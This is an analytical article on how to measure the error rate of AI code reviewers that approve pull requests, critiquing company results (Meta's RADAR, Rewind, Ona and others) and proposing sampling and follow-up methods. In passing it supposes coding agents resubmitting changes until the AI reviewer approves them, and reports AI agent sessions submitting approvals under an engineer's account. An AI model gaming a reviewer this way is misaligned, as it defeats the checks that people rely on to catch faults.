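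In the paper's example, the risk score alone would make the incident rate of unflagged diffs about a thirteenth that of flagged diffs. That is more favourable than Meta's earlier published results. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of the score on past diffs with known outcomes, ranking the diffs by predicted risk and counting how many of the incident-causing ones fell in the riskiest 5, 10 or 50 percent. The version then in production was a simple statistical model that used facts such as the number of files modified and the author's experience with them. The best version was a language model that Meta had trained on its own diffs and incidents. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar test with 27.3 percent of diffs flagged. The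 last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

| Version of the risk score | Diffs flagged | Incident-causing diffs caught | Incident rate of unflagged diffs, relative to flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the RADAR paper | 10% | 60% | 1/13 |
| Statistical model, 2024 | 10% | 27.9% | 1/3.5 |
| Best language model, 2024 | 10% | about 42% | 1/7 |
| Statistical model, 2025 | 27.3% | 60.8% | 1/4 |
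| Statistical model, 2024 | 50% | 84.6% | 1/5.5 |
| Best language model, 2024 | 50% | about 89% | 1/8 |

Human review was standard at Meta on both sides of the cut-off, so these gaps come from sorting diffs by risk and not from a change of reviewer. The gaps are smaller than a factor of 50, but RADAR uses stricter cut-offs than most of those in the table. By default, it considers only the safest 5 percent of diffs written by people. For diffs written by bots, the limit is usually the safest 20 percent, or 50 percent for sources with a good record. The safest 5 percent of diffs should have an even lower incident rate than the safest 50 percent.

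The score is also only one of RADAR's filters. RADAR excludes diffs that need additional reviews, diffs containing certain phrases, and code that falls under US financial-reporting law. It considers a person's diff only if that person belongs to an on-call rotation. Many of the bot diffs come from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of change, such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and few reverts. So Meta selects part of the queue by its recent record on incidents and reverts, the same outcomes the paper reports.

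Even the AI reviewer selects for low-risk diffs, because it approves only changes in safe categories, which include formatting, documentation, new tests and dead code removal. An edit to a comment won't take down a service, whoever approves it. The reviewer also looks for logic errors and security holes, and it may well catch many of them, but the paper does not report how many bad diffs it declined. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the factor of 50 comes from the score, the rules, the safe categories or the detection of actual bugs.

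Sorting diffs by risk may explain much of why incidents and reverts are rarer among RADAR diffs. Meta's risk score mainly predicts incidents, and these are 50 times rarer among RADAR diffs, while reverts are only three times rarer. A reviewer that caught faults of every kind might reduce the two more evenly. This inference is weak because engineers also revert changes for reasons that have little to do with faults, and no reviewer could prevent those reverts.

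Meta had seen similar results from the risk score before RADAR existed. It used to block most changes during busy periods such as the holiday shopping season, but then began to let low-risk diffs through. In one winter period that Mockus and colleagues describe, Meta blocked only 16 percent of diffs at first, landed 42 percent more than a year earlier, and had 52 percent fewer outages. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) adds that during a major event in 2024 the company landed more than 10,000 changes that the old rules would have stopped, "with minimal production impact". If an AI had approved those changes, this result would have seemed to be strong evidence that automated review works.

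The denominators are a separate problem, because Adams and colleagues give the revert and incident rates "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", and RADAR landed only 62 percent of those. The paper does not explain what happened to the other 203,570. If their authors abandoned them, they could never cause an incident, and counting them makes RADAR's rates too low. Dividing by landed diffs would raise both rates by a factor of 1.6. Reverts would then be about 54 percent as frequent as among other diffs, instead of 33 percent, and incidents about a thirty-first as frequent. If the 203,570 landed after a person approved them, RADAR's figures include many human approvals. It's also possible that some were abandoned and others landed. In each case RADAR would still have the better record, but the published ratios would not describe the diffs that it landed on its own. The paper also gives only ratios,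 so readers can't tell how many incidents they are based on.

RADAR's published rates combine cases in which it has different kinds of authority. Some bot diffs come from fixed transformations that Meta approved in advance, and these skip the AI reviewer. Other bot diffs wait for a set time before landing, during which a person can reject them. Some human-written diffs land first and get a human review afterwards.

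According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined every incident by hand. Its wording is garbled, but they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is encouraging, though the experts already knew the outcome of each case, and the paper doesn't describe how they reached their judgments or whether anyone checked them.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random, so unobserved differences may affect the results, and that their safety comparison "is not a causal estimate". They add that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, revert a change as a precaution, or blame the wrong diff when several land together. But they conclude, less cautiously, that relaxing the risk threshold increased the number of automatic approvals "without degrading safety".

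It would help a good deal if Meta used its existing data to compare the diffs that RADAR landed with those that a person approved, within each band of risk score and type of change. Meta could also report results by organisation. The paper mentions one organisation that effectively bypasses the risk score for bot diffs and relies on the AI reviewer. The incident rate for those diffs would be a better measure of the AI reviewer than the company-wide average.

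### Agreement on the changes the AI approved

Rewind reported in June 2026 that its AI approved about 40 percent of pull requests, that human reviewers agreed with its approvals about 99 percent of the time, and that none of its approvals had led to a revert or incident. The figures cover two weeks. In the first week, the AI posted verdicts that had no effect on merging, and in the second, its approvals counted in some repositories.

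Rewind says the 40 percent "runs hot" because of updates to its internal libraries. When the company releases a new version of a library, every service that depends on it needs a one-line change to pick up the new version. A single release can generate dozens of these pull requests, and the AI approves them readily. Rewind doesn't give separate figures for these updates, but if they made up 15 of every 100 pull requests, and the AI approved all 15 along with 30 percent of the rest, its overall approval rate would be 40.5 percent.

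It's reasonable to let an AI approve these updates, since Rewind has already tested the library. But they add less evidence than their number suggests. If the new version of the library is sound, all 40 updates that pull it in will probably be fine, and if it has a serious fault, many of them may fail together. Forty clean updates therefore count as 40 successes but test little more than one release. The usual formulas for confidence intervals treat each change as independent, so they would make such a record look more conclusive than it is.

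Rewind contrasts its 40 percent rate with Intercom's 19 percent and attributes the difference to its own careful policies and specialised reviewers. But Rewind's AI looks at every pull request, while Intercom's looks at 60 percent of them. As a share of the pull requests the AI looks at, Intercom's rate is 32 percent, which is a fairer figure to compare with Rewind's 40. Library updates could account for the remaining gap. Rewind's article also gives its target first as 30 to 40 percent of pull requests and later as 30 to 40 percent of low-risk ones.

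The 99 percent agreement covers only changes that the AI approved and a person also reviewed, so it estimates how often the AI's approvals are right, as judged by those reviewers. On Vercel's low-risk pull requests, where reviewers rarely asked for changes, a script that approved everything would have agreed with people 98 or 99 percent of the time. Rewind had required 90 percent agreement before it let the AI's approvals count, a threshold that almost any approver could meet on easy changes.

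The human opinions were not independent either. Even in the first week, the AI posted its verdict as a formal review on the pull request, where the human reviewer could read it before deciding. In the second week, people no longer had to review every change the AI approved, and Rewind does not explain how they came to review the ones they did.

Rewind also doesn't say how many changes the 99 percent is based on. It merges around 40 pull requests a day, so two working weeks would give about 400 merges and 160 AI approvals. With 160 approvals, 99 percent means one or two disagreements. If all 160 merged and Rewind reverted none, the confidence interval for the revert rate would still extend to 2.3 percent, and the latest changes would have been live for only a few days.

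Rewind asks readers to treat its numbers as "directional", which is about right. It may already have better evidence. Before building the system, it ran a simulation on roughly 3,000 old pull requests and looked at where the AI would have disagreed with the people who shipped them. It has published the cost estimate from that simulation but not the disagreements. The most interesting disagreements would be changes that the AI would have approved but a person sent back.

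### Accepted comments, clean records and falling revert rates

*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) reports that engineers at Ona accepted 88 percent of the AI's review comments, and that the team then asked whether an AI with that record could approve some pull requests outright. But the acceptance rate doesn't count the problems the AI missed, and the safety of an approval depends on those. Suppose a batch of changes contains 50 faults and the AI makes 25 comments, of which 22 identify real faults. If engineers accept only those 22, the acceptance rate is 88 percent, even though the AI missed 28 faults.

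Ona relied on more than the 88 percent figure. Its low-risk policy also excluded changes of 1,000 lines or more and any edit to areas such as authentication or database structure. Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149 over four weeks. He gives no revert or incident rate for either period. The rise in merges probably overstates the extra work done, since he also says that engineers now write smaller pull requests, which are more likely to qualify.

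Bates writes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the AI at Customer.io, a maker of customer messaging software, approves over 60 percent of pull requests, and that 500 AI-approved changes led to no production incidents. There is no comparison group. If one change in 1,000 caused an incident, a team would get through 500 changes without one about 61 percent of the time, whoever approved them. Bates also explains that the AI may withhold approval without having found a problem, because a change needs more evidence, such as tests, for its level of complexity. The approval rate therefore depends on the thresholds Customer.io set as well as on the quality of the code.

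Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. These figures are a good sign for the team's process as a whole and make a collapse in quality unlikely. The number of reverts may still have risen, though. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 percent, the team would have had 20 percent more reverts.

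The revert rate could also fall without any improvement in review. A team might merge 1,000 changes in June and revert 20 of them, or 2 percent. In September it might merge another 1,000 changes of the same kind and again revert 20, but also merge 1,100 small, easy changes and revert three of those. Its revert rate would then be 23 in 2,100, or 1.1 percent, a fall of 45 percent. Wang's figures don't show that this happened on the Claude Code team, but agents make small changes easy to produce, and the headline numbers fit this explanation as well as they fit better reviewing. Greater use of feature flags would also lower the rate, because the team can switch off a faulty feature with its flag instead of reverting the code.

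The total combines changes that had zero, one or two human approvers. The result may be partly due to the people who review the riskier changes, the tests, and the newer models that write the code. To judge the AI's approvals, one would compare the revert rate for changes that no person approved with the rate for similar changes in June.

The developer who writes as paddo looked for missed bugs more directly. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), he describes having models from other companies review his code after Claude has reviewed it. Over about five weeks, there were 51 such reviews. In 45 of them the second model found at least one bug that Claude then accepted as real, and in 29 it found at least one serious bug. One serious bug caused a refund to be counted twice after a payment timed out. The 51 reviews cover few distinct changes. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes,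 and a single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found one. Some of the bugs were introduced in commits made after Claude's review. He calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark", and it concerns his own setup, not the Claude Code team's. But his logs identify specific bugs that an AI reviewer missed, which a revert rate does not.

### The results side by side

The table lists each company's main result with the evidence that would help most in judging its AI's approvals.

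| Source | Main result | Denominator | Comparison group | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | No reverts without human review | 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review | 513 low-risk pull requests with a human reviewer, mostly by the author's choice | Random assignment to review; a larger sample |
| Intercom | 19.2% approved by AI | All pull requests; 60% evaluated | None | Faults caught and missed among the changes evaluated |
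| Intercom | 0.53% of AI-written backend changes reverted | AI-written changes, whoever approved them | Human-written changes (5.39%) | Revert rates by approver, for similar changes |
| Adams and colleagues (Meta) | A third of the revert rate, a fiftieth of the incident rate | 535,290 diffs reviewed, of which RADAR landed 331,720 | All non-RADAR diffs | Rates per landed diff, compared within bands of risk |
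| Rewind | 99% human agreement | AI-approved pull requests that a person also reviewed; number not given | None | Independent human verdicts, including on changes the AI declined |
| Stark (Ona) | 88% of comments accepted | Comments the AI made | None | Faults the AI missed; revert and incident rates |
| Bates (Customer.io) | No incidents | 500 AI-approved pull requests | None | Incident rate for similar changes that people approved |
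| Wang (Claude Code) | Reverted share down by over 40% | All merged pull requests | The same team in June | Revert rates by number of human approvers, for similar changes |

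## Deciding which approvals were wrong

Most of the companies' figures rely on reverts, incidents or human agreement to identify wrong approvals. Each of these reveals only some of the bad changes, and a team can't tell how many it is missing until it has decided what counts as a bad change. Setting that definition in advance matters because borderline cases can change the result. If an audit of 500 AI approvals finds five clear faults and ten arguable ones, the share of wrong approvals is 1 percent without the arguable cases and 3 percent with them, and people who already prefer one figure will find reasons to justify it.

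### What makes a change bad

A definition can cover four kinds of fault. The most familiar is a functional defect. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can find bugs in whole codebases, defines a bug as behaviour that diverges from the software's expected behaviour. The second is a security flaw, which can exist even in code that does everything its author intended. For example, a receipt page might show any order to anyone who edits the number in the address. The third is a missed requirement, where the change works but isn't what someone asked for. The shop's rounding fix might round each item correctly when the finance department wanted rounding on the total. The fourth is a change that makes the code harder to maintain, for example by copying the rounding rule into a second file. This last kind causes the most arguments because nearly any code could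 be tidier. A team can limit it to problems it names in advance, such as duplicated business rules or new behaviour without a test.

Reviewers can't detect some faults from the repository alone, such as a breach of a rounding rule that a finance department never wrote down. Lieret and colleagues call a bug discoverable if the repository shows what the correct behaviour would be, for instance in documentation, types or tests. They kept a bug only if three language models all judged it discoverable, which removed 40 percent of the candidates. An evaluation of AI approvals should still count undiscoverable faults, because they harm users just as much. It should record them separately, though, because a better AI reviewer wouldn't have caught them.

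Faulty code can do no harm until a later change uses it differently. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) describes four such bugs. A simple rule is to count the later change as bad, because the product worked before it and failed after it, and to count the earlier change as bad only if someone could have triggered the fault at the time. An existing fault doesn't count against a change that neither worsened nor exposed it.

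Slower code needs its own rule because developers sometimes accept a slowdown as a trade-off. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026) catalogues 668 groups of performance regressions in open-source databases, and developers had accepted the slowdown in 120 of them. A team might count approving a slowdown as wrong only if it exceeds a stated limit and the pull request's author didn't declare it.

The definition should also apply to the version that merged. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial-technology startup, reports that an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals. Both requests merged without the fix, so both were bad changes by the reviewer's own standard.

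Severity levels stop a spelling mistake from counting as much as a data leak. A team could use four:

| Severity | Meaning | Example at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Lost data, a security breach, wrong charges or an outage | The rounding change overcharges customers |
| Major | A feature fails for some users, who have no easy way around it | Refunds fail on discounted orders |
| Minor | Limited harm, or an easy way around it | A help page gives the wrong phone number |
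| Trivial | Not worth delaying the merge for | A comment contains a spelling mistake |

The first three levels would count as bad, and the team would report each separately. Severity should depend on what the fault could plausibly have done. An overcharging bug is still critical if someone happens to notice it within ten minutes, and the AI was just as wrong to approve it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and others to track the rate of defects and the time to discovery by severity. That would show, for example, whether a team finds critical faults quickly but rarely finds minor ones.

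People will still disagree about individual changes. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed, then had an AI agent and a human check the list for mistakes. In a sample of 100, the agent rejected 17 bugs and the human 12, but only six were rejected by both. Agreement was higher for bugs that AI agents claimed to have found. AI judges had to try to demonstrate each of these bugs with a realistic input, and a human grader who hadn't seen their verdicts agreed with 93 percent of them when both reached a conclusion.

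To handle disputes, a team can have two people judge each change separately. Anyone who calls a change bad must describe an input or situation, what the code does in it, and what it should do instead. For a maintenance problem, they name the rule the change breaks. If the two disagree, a third person decides. If the third person can't decide, the change stays in the results as disputed, and the team reports a range. With 12 bad changes and six disputed ones among 1,000 approvals, the wrong-approval share is 1.2 to 1.8 percent. A team that has set a limit on wrong approvals should compare the higher figure with it.

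### What later events reveal

Reading changes takes time, so teams prefer evidence that accumulates by itself. The table compares the usual signals with expert judgment.

| Signal | What it misses | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | Faults that engineers repair with a new change, switch off with a flag or never notice | Usually hours to weeks after the merge | Engineers also revert as a precaution, or because plans changed |
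| Rollback (returning the running service to an earlier release) | Faults that don't show soon after release | Usually minutes to days | One release may contain many changes |
| Incident | Everything except serious, visible failures | Minutes to months | Several changes may have landed together |
| Follow-up fix | Faults that nobody reports or thinks worth fixing | Days to years | An improvement can look like a fix, and a fix may not name the change it repairs |
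| Bug tracing | Faults without a fix, and many whose fix only adds code | After the fix | The method may blame whoever last touched the line |
| Expert judgment | Faults that appear only in live use or depend on unwritten requirements | As soon as someone reads the change | The expert may mistake intended behaviour for a fault |

Better records reduce some of these errors. Vercel, for example, used its activity log to match each rolled-back release to the pull request that triggered it.

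Reverts are the easiest signal to count, and they give the biggest underestimates. Suppose a team reverts five of every 1,000 AI-approved changes, a rate of 0.5 percent, and every revert undoes a bad change. If the team reverts only one bad change in five, there were 25 bad changes per 1,000, and 2.5 percent of the approvals were wrong. Engineers repaired some of the other 20 with a new change and never noticed the rest. In general,

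wrong-approval share = revert rate × share of reverts that undo a bad change ÷ share of bad changes that the team reverts

If one revert in five was only a precaution, the estimate falls from 2.5 to 2 percent.

One in five is a made-up figure, and the real share of bad changes that get reverted may be lower. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counted about 0.43 million reverts among 3.37 million fix-related commits in 22 large C and C++ projects, or 13 percent. If each of those commits dealt with one bad change, a revert rate of 0.5 percent would mean that nearly 4 percent of changes were bad. This estimate is rough because some bad changes need several fixes and some reverts have nothing to do with faults. Nam and colleagues also had a language model read 6,257 reverted changes. They discarded about half of the changes, mostly because the explanation for the revert didn't show clearly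 that the change was defective. A team can avoid this problem by requiring engineers to choose a reason for each revert.

### When critical code gets more reverts

The share of bad changes that a team reverts also varies with the kind of code. If a payment fault appears, someone will probably undo the change within the hour. If a help page has the wrong phone number, someone will correct it in the next edit, if anyone notices. AI reviewers mostly get the second kind of change, which distorts any comparison with people. In this hypothetical example, the AI approves low-risk changes and people approve changes to critical code:

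| | AI-approved, low-risk | Human-approved, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad changes | 400 (4%) | 100 (1%) |
| Chance that the team reverts a bad change | 10% | 50% |
| Reverts | 40 | 50 |
| Revert rate | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The AI has the lower revert rate, although its approvals are wrong four times as often. If we assume that the team reverts one bad change in five everywhere and multiply both rates by five, we get 2 percent for the AI against 2.5 percent, so the AI still looks better. If the team then let the AI approve critical code, and 4 percent of its approvals were still wrong, its revert rate would rise from 0.4 to 2 percent, and the AI would seem to have got much worse.

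To correct for this, the team needs to know the chance that a bad change gets reverted in each group. It can take a random sample of changes that merged several months ago, have people work out which were bad, and count how many of those it had already reverted. The chance may also depend on the approver, even within one risk group. A person who reviewed the rounding change may remember it when a customer complains about a bill, but nobody may remember a change that only the AI read.

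### Tracing a bug back to its source

Bug tracing covers faults that engineers repaired without a revert. The standard method, SZZ, is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It finds the lines that a fix altered or deleted, looks up the last earlier change to each line, and attributes the bug to those changes.

Kondo and colleagues tested SZZ on 79 fixes to Java code in which the developers had named the change that introduced the bug. The basic method found 52 of these 79 changes, or 66 percent, but it also flagged 134 others, so only 28 percent of the changes it flagged were correct. Versions that skip cosmetic edits or refactoring did no better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, used SZZ to link fixes to the pull requests that caused the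 bugs. A language model checked 1,168 of these links and confirmed 736.

SZZ's errors could make an AI reviewer look worse than it is. Suppose the AI approves a change that only tidies a rounding function, and an engineer later fixes a fault that had been in that function for years. SZZ is likely to attribute the fault to the tidying, because that was the last change to the lines the engineer fixed. Routers send a lot of refactoring and formatting changes to AI reviewers, so SZZ may count many old faults as the AI's mistakes.

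SZZ also works poorly when the original mistake was an omission. If the developer who wrote the rounding fix forgot to handle refunds, the repair may consist entirely of new lines, which have no earlier version to trace. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) ran four tracing tools in nine configurations on artificial project histories with known answers. None solved any of the 17 cases that involved omissions or deletions, and in the 14 where the fix only added code, none identified any commit as the source of the bug. Artificial histories can't show how often this happens in real projects, but omissions are common. Paina and colleagues classified 18 percent of the bugs that maintainers fixed as incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for an input type the program is supposed to support.

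AI agents trace bugs much better. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code the same 79 fixes and let it search each project's history freely. It found 78 percent of the changes that introduced the bugs, and 77 percent of the changes it identified were correct. Each investigation took about 50 seconds and cost 17 cents. In 22 cases, its answer differed from the developers' in at least one of three attempts. Claude Code was wrong in six of these, the developers were wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous.

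Claude Code's score on a combined measure of both percentages rose from 0.77 to 0.94 after the researchers corrected or removed the problem cases. The higher score probably overstates how well it would do in everyday use, because the researchers rechecked only the cases where Claude Code had disagreed with the developers, so any errors the two shared are still in the data. A real team also can't drop its ambiguous bugs. Still, an agent that suggests a culprit for a person to confirm is now cheap enough to run on every serious fix.

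Even with good tools, some bugs remain untraced, and the share varies between codebases. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* gives a known starting point for 44 percent of its performance regressions overall, 94 percent of those in the database SQLite, and 30 percent of those in databases that run as separate servers. If the AI approves changes in the harder-to-trace part of a codebase, it will appear to cause fewer bugs than it does.

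### How long faults stay hidden

Several studies measure how long bugs survive, but they count from different starting points. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) covers 16 Java and Python projects. Developers fixed many faults on the day they appeared. Among the rest, the most common lifetimes were 256 to 512 days in the Java projects and 128 to 256 days in the Python ones. These are underestimates, because the researchers dated each fault from the oldest version in which they could reproduce it.

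Lieret and colleagues report longer delays. In the versions they gave to the AI agents, the faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the fix typically came 293 days later. But they chose the version of each project with the most bugs at once, and a bug that lasts three years is far more likely to be present at any given moment than one that lasts a day, so a typical new bug is probably found sooner.

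The delay continues after a fault is found. *SoK* (2026), a survey of bugs in operating-system kernels, reports a median of 35 days from the first observed crash to the fix, and 13 percent of the bugs took more than a year. Some fixes are also incomplete. According to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), Linux kernel developers took 50 to 200 days to discover most of the incomplete fixes studied, and one lasted 1,564 days.

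All of these projects are open source, and many are libraries or kernels. A broken checkout on a busy website may show up within minutes, but even there, a fault in the year-end tax report may not show up until the end of the year.

The absence of a fix is weak evidence that a change was good, because some faults take years to fix and others are never fixed. In Paina and colleagues' study, maintainers fixed 2,457 of the bugs present at the start of 2025 within 18 months. From the pace of those fixes, the researchers estimate that the total will reach 5,200 to 5,900 after five years, so the first 18 months would reveal less than half of the bugs fixed by then. AI agents also found many real bugs in the same code that the maintainers hadn't fixed, and most of those may go unfixed for another decade. Perhaps the maintainers wouldn't care about many of them, which is a reason to judge severity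 separately.

### A fixed follow-up period

These delays make the reviewer with the most recent approvals, usually the AI, look better than it is. Suppose a team eventually reverts ten in every 1,000 changes, whoever approved them, and three of those ten reverts come within 30 days. If people approved 1,000 changes two years ago and the AI approved 1,000 similar ones last month, the team will count ten reverts against people and three against the AI. Rapid growth in the number of changes has the same effect, because a larger share of them is recent.

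The team can fix this by giving every change the same time to fail. With a 90-day period, it leaves out changes merged less than 90 days ago and counts only the reverts, incidents and fixes that came within 90 days of each merge. In the earlier example, a 30-day period gives three reverts for each group. If a change is behind a feature flag, the period should start when users get the feature, since it can't fail for them while it's switched off.

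A longer follow-up period reveals more faults but delays the answer, and by then the team may have replaced the model that gave the approvals. A team could use 30 days as an early warning and 90 days for its main comparison, then check the same changes again after a year to see how many faults the shorter periods missed. All of these periods are too long if the team must decide whether to adopt a new model next week, so for that decision it needs people to read a sample of the model's approvals.

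### Why an ordinary human approval is a poor answer key

Using the approvals that people have already given would take much less work. A team could run the AI on last year's pull requests and count each disagreement with the human reviewer as an error by the AI. This assumes that the human reviewers examined the changes and were usually right.

Many approvals show no sign that the reviewer examined the code. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 public repositories. Excluding trivial changes, 62 percent of approvals contained no words, and reviewers had formally requested changes on one in 23 merged pull requests. Reviewsaur sells quizzes meant to make reviewers understand what they approve, so it has an interest in bad news about code review. The company also acknowledges that a silent reviewer may have read the code or discussed it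 elsewhere.

The quick approvals that prompted Vercel's trial included high-risk changes. Vercel, which has a commercial interest of its own, counted about 12 percent of high-risk pull requests as rubber-stamped both before and during the trial. Yet when the trial cut the average reviewer's load from 13 pull requests a week to about five, the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6 to 27 percent. The pull requests may have differed between the two periods, but if lighter workloads explain even part of the rise, reviewers had been approving changes they would have questioned with more time.

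Human reviewers' standards may also drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 37 percent in the second half, and comments on the code fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. Reviews of human-written changes in the same projects didn't become more lenient over those months. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out that the agents had improved. But if reviewers were paying less attention, an AI reviewer that approves nearly everything would have agreed with them increasingly often without improving.

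Some approvals recorded under a person's account were submitted by an AI. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, AI agent sessions submitted all 88 approvals that the lead engineer's account gave to colleagues' pull requests. A team that treated those approvals as the correct answers when testing an AI reviewer would be measuring whether one AI agrees with another.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with AI, cites earlier research at Microsoft in which reviews rarely caught deep logic errors. Yang and colleagues found that most review comments are about other things. Of the 8,639 code review discussions they sampled after removing low-quality ones, only 865 met their standard for a bug that someone had spotted and the author had fixed before the merge. They also collected 689 bugs that came to light only after the change was merged. These figures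 don't give a catch rate, because that would require knowing how many bad changes the reviewers saw in total.

Missed faults can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are bad, and that both the human reviewers and the AI approve all the good ones. The human reviewers catch 20 of the bad changes. The AI catches 30, including 12 that the human reviewers caught and 18 that they missed.

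| | True result | Scored against human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong approvals | 20 | 8 |
| AI's needless declines | 0 | 18 |
| Agreement with people | – | 97.4% |
| Agreement of a script that approves everything | – | 98% |

The human answer key counts 12 of the AI's 20 wrong approvals as correct, because people made the same mistakes. It also counts 18 of the AI's correct objections as false alarms. Under this key, the script scores higher than the AI even though it catches no bad pull requests.

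Human reviewers also reject good changes. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had project maintainers review patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written patches already known to be good, according to LeadDev. A rejection given without a reason is therefore no more reliable than an approval given without one. The most useful part of an ordinary review is a specific objection that led the author to fix a fault, because it identifies a version of the change that was bad.

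## Choosing which changes people will check

Because later events and ordinary approvals both leave many bad changes undetected, someone has to read a sample of changes and judge each against the team's definition. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, a team has time to read a few hundred. The set of changes it should sample from depends on what it wants to know.

Suppose a team opens 10,000 changes in a quarter. The router sends 4,000 straight to people. The AI reviews the other 6,000, approving 5,000 and declining 1,000.

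| Question | Changes to sample from |
|---|---|
| What share of the AI's approvals are wrong? | The 5,000 approvals |
| What share of the bad changes it reviews does the AI catch? | The 5,000 approvals and the 1,000 declines |
| How accurate would the AI be on all of the team's changes? | All 10,000, with an AI verdict on each |

For the second question, the checkers should judge a sample of the declined changes by the same definition they use for the approvals, even though people already read declined changes in the normal course of work. They should read the version that the AI declined, because the author may have fixed the change afterward.

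The share of bad changes the AI catches can depend heavily on how many of its declined changes were bad. Suppose the team checks 300 approvals and finds nothing wrong. By a rule explained below, it can then be fairly confident that no more than 1 percent of the approvals, or 50 changes, are bad. If 400 of the declined changes were bad, the AI caught at least 400 out of 450 bad changes, or 89 percent. If the approval check gave the same result but only 40 of the declined changes were bad, as might happen on an easy queue, the AI may have caught as few as 40 out of 90, or 44 percent.

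The third question is harder because the AI never gave a verdict on the 4,000 changes that went straight to people.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI reviews every change and the team records its verdict, but people still review everything as before and the verdict doesn't affect the merge. This gives the team verdicts on the authentication and payment changes that its router would never let the AI approve, without extra risk. Rewind pays about $0.73 per review on average, so 1,000 changes would cost about $730.

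Each record should include the exact version of the change and the versions of the model, instructions and policy that produced the verdict. Human reviewers shouldn't see the verdict, since it may influence them, but some trial modes show it. Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests* (2026) describes a "dry run" in which the company's AI posts its decision as a comment but approves nothing. Dash0 then compares each decision with what the human reviewers did next and suggests turning on automatic approval once the two match. This treats ordinary human approvals as correct, even though the reviewers may have read the AI's decision first.

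AutoMerge also doesn't score changes to protected paths, such as billing, so a dry run with those protections on gives no verdicts on some of the most important code. A team could leave those paths unprotected during the dry run, since AutoMerge can't approve anything then.

A team in a hurry can run the AI on old changes instead. The AI should see the repository as it stood at the time. It should also see each change as the author first submitted it for review, because human reviewers may have removed faults before it merged.

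Most teams will adjust the AI's instructions during the shadow period. Vercel spent about three weeks revising its classifier's prompt before the results met its accuracy thresholds. That is a good use of the time, but the final measurement should come from changes that arrive after the last revision, because a prompt revised until it does well on certain changes will probably do less well on new ones.

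Shadow running can't show how people will behave once the approvals count. After Vercel let low-risk changes merge without review, the average active author went from 2.6 pull requests a week to 3.8. The busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 pm, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. A fault merged late on a Saturday may do more damage than the same fault merged on a Tuesday afternoon, when more colleagues are around to notice it.

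Authors may also test their work less once they expect the reviewer to approve it easily, or more once they know that nobody else will read it. Coding agents may revise and resubmit a change until the AI approves it. A team can't predict these effects from reverts during the shadow period, because a person still read every change and may have caught what the AI missed. The team therefore has to keep sampling changes for people to check after the AI's approvals start to count.

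### Random samples and convenient ones

To draw a random sample, the team can have a program pick each change with a set probability, say 1 in 10, as soon as the AI gives its verdict. The program records the probability and the result of the draw, which the team needs to work out how many changes each checked one represents. A change picked at 1 in 10 represents ten changes, so five bad ones in the sample imply about 50 in total. The probability can differ between kinds of change, as long as it is always known and never zero.

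The checkers then have to read every approval the program picked. Suppose it picks 300, and the checkers read 280, find no faults, and skip 20 because the changes are long and tangled. If all 20 were bad, the wrong-approval share in the sample would be 6.7 percent. That's unlikely, but one would expect to find faults in long and tangled changes, and replacing them with 20 shorter ones would leave those faults uncounted.

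Checking the changes that have already drawn attention in some other way can give inaccurate results. The next table uses invented numbers to show how large the error can be. It assumes that 50 of the 5,000 approvals, or 1 percent, are bad.

| Approvals checked | Number | Bad | Apparent wrong-approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Someone asked for a human review | 600 | 15 | 2.5% |
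| Someone complained | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| An AI comment got a thumbs-down | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| The team later reverted the change | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Changes that someone wants reviewed are probably harder than average, which would make the AI's approvals look worse than they are. The opposite error can occur at Rewind, where anyone can type a command that brings in a human reviewer and stops the AI from approving the change by itself. The changes that worried people most then never enter the AI's record, so the remaining approvals look safer.

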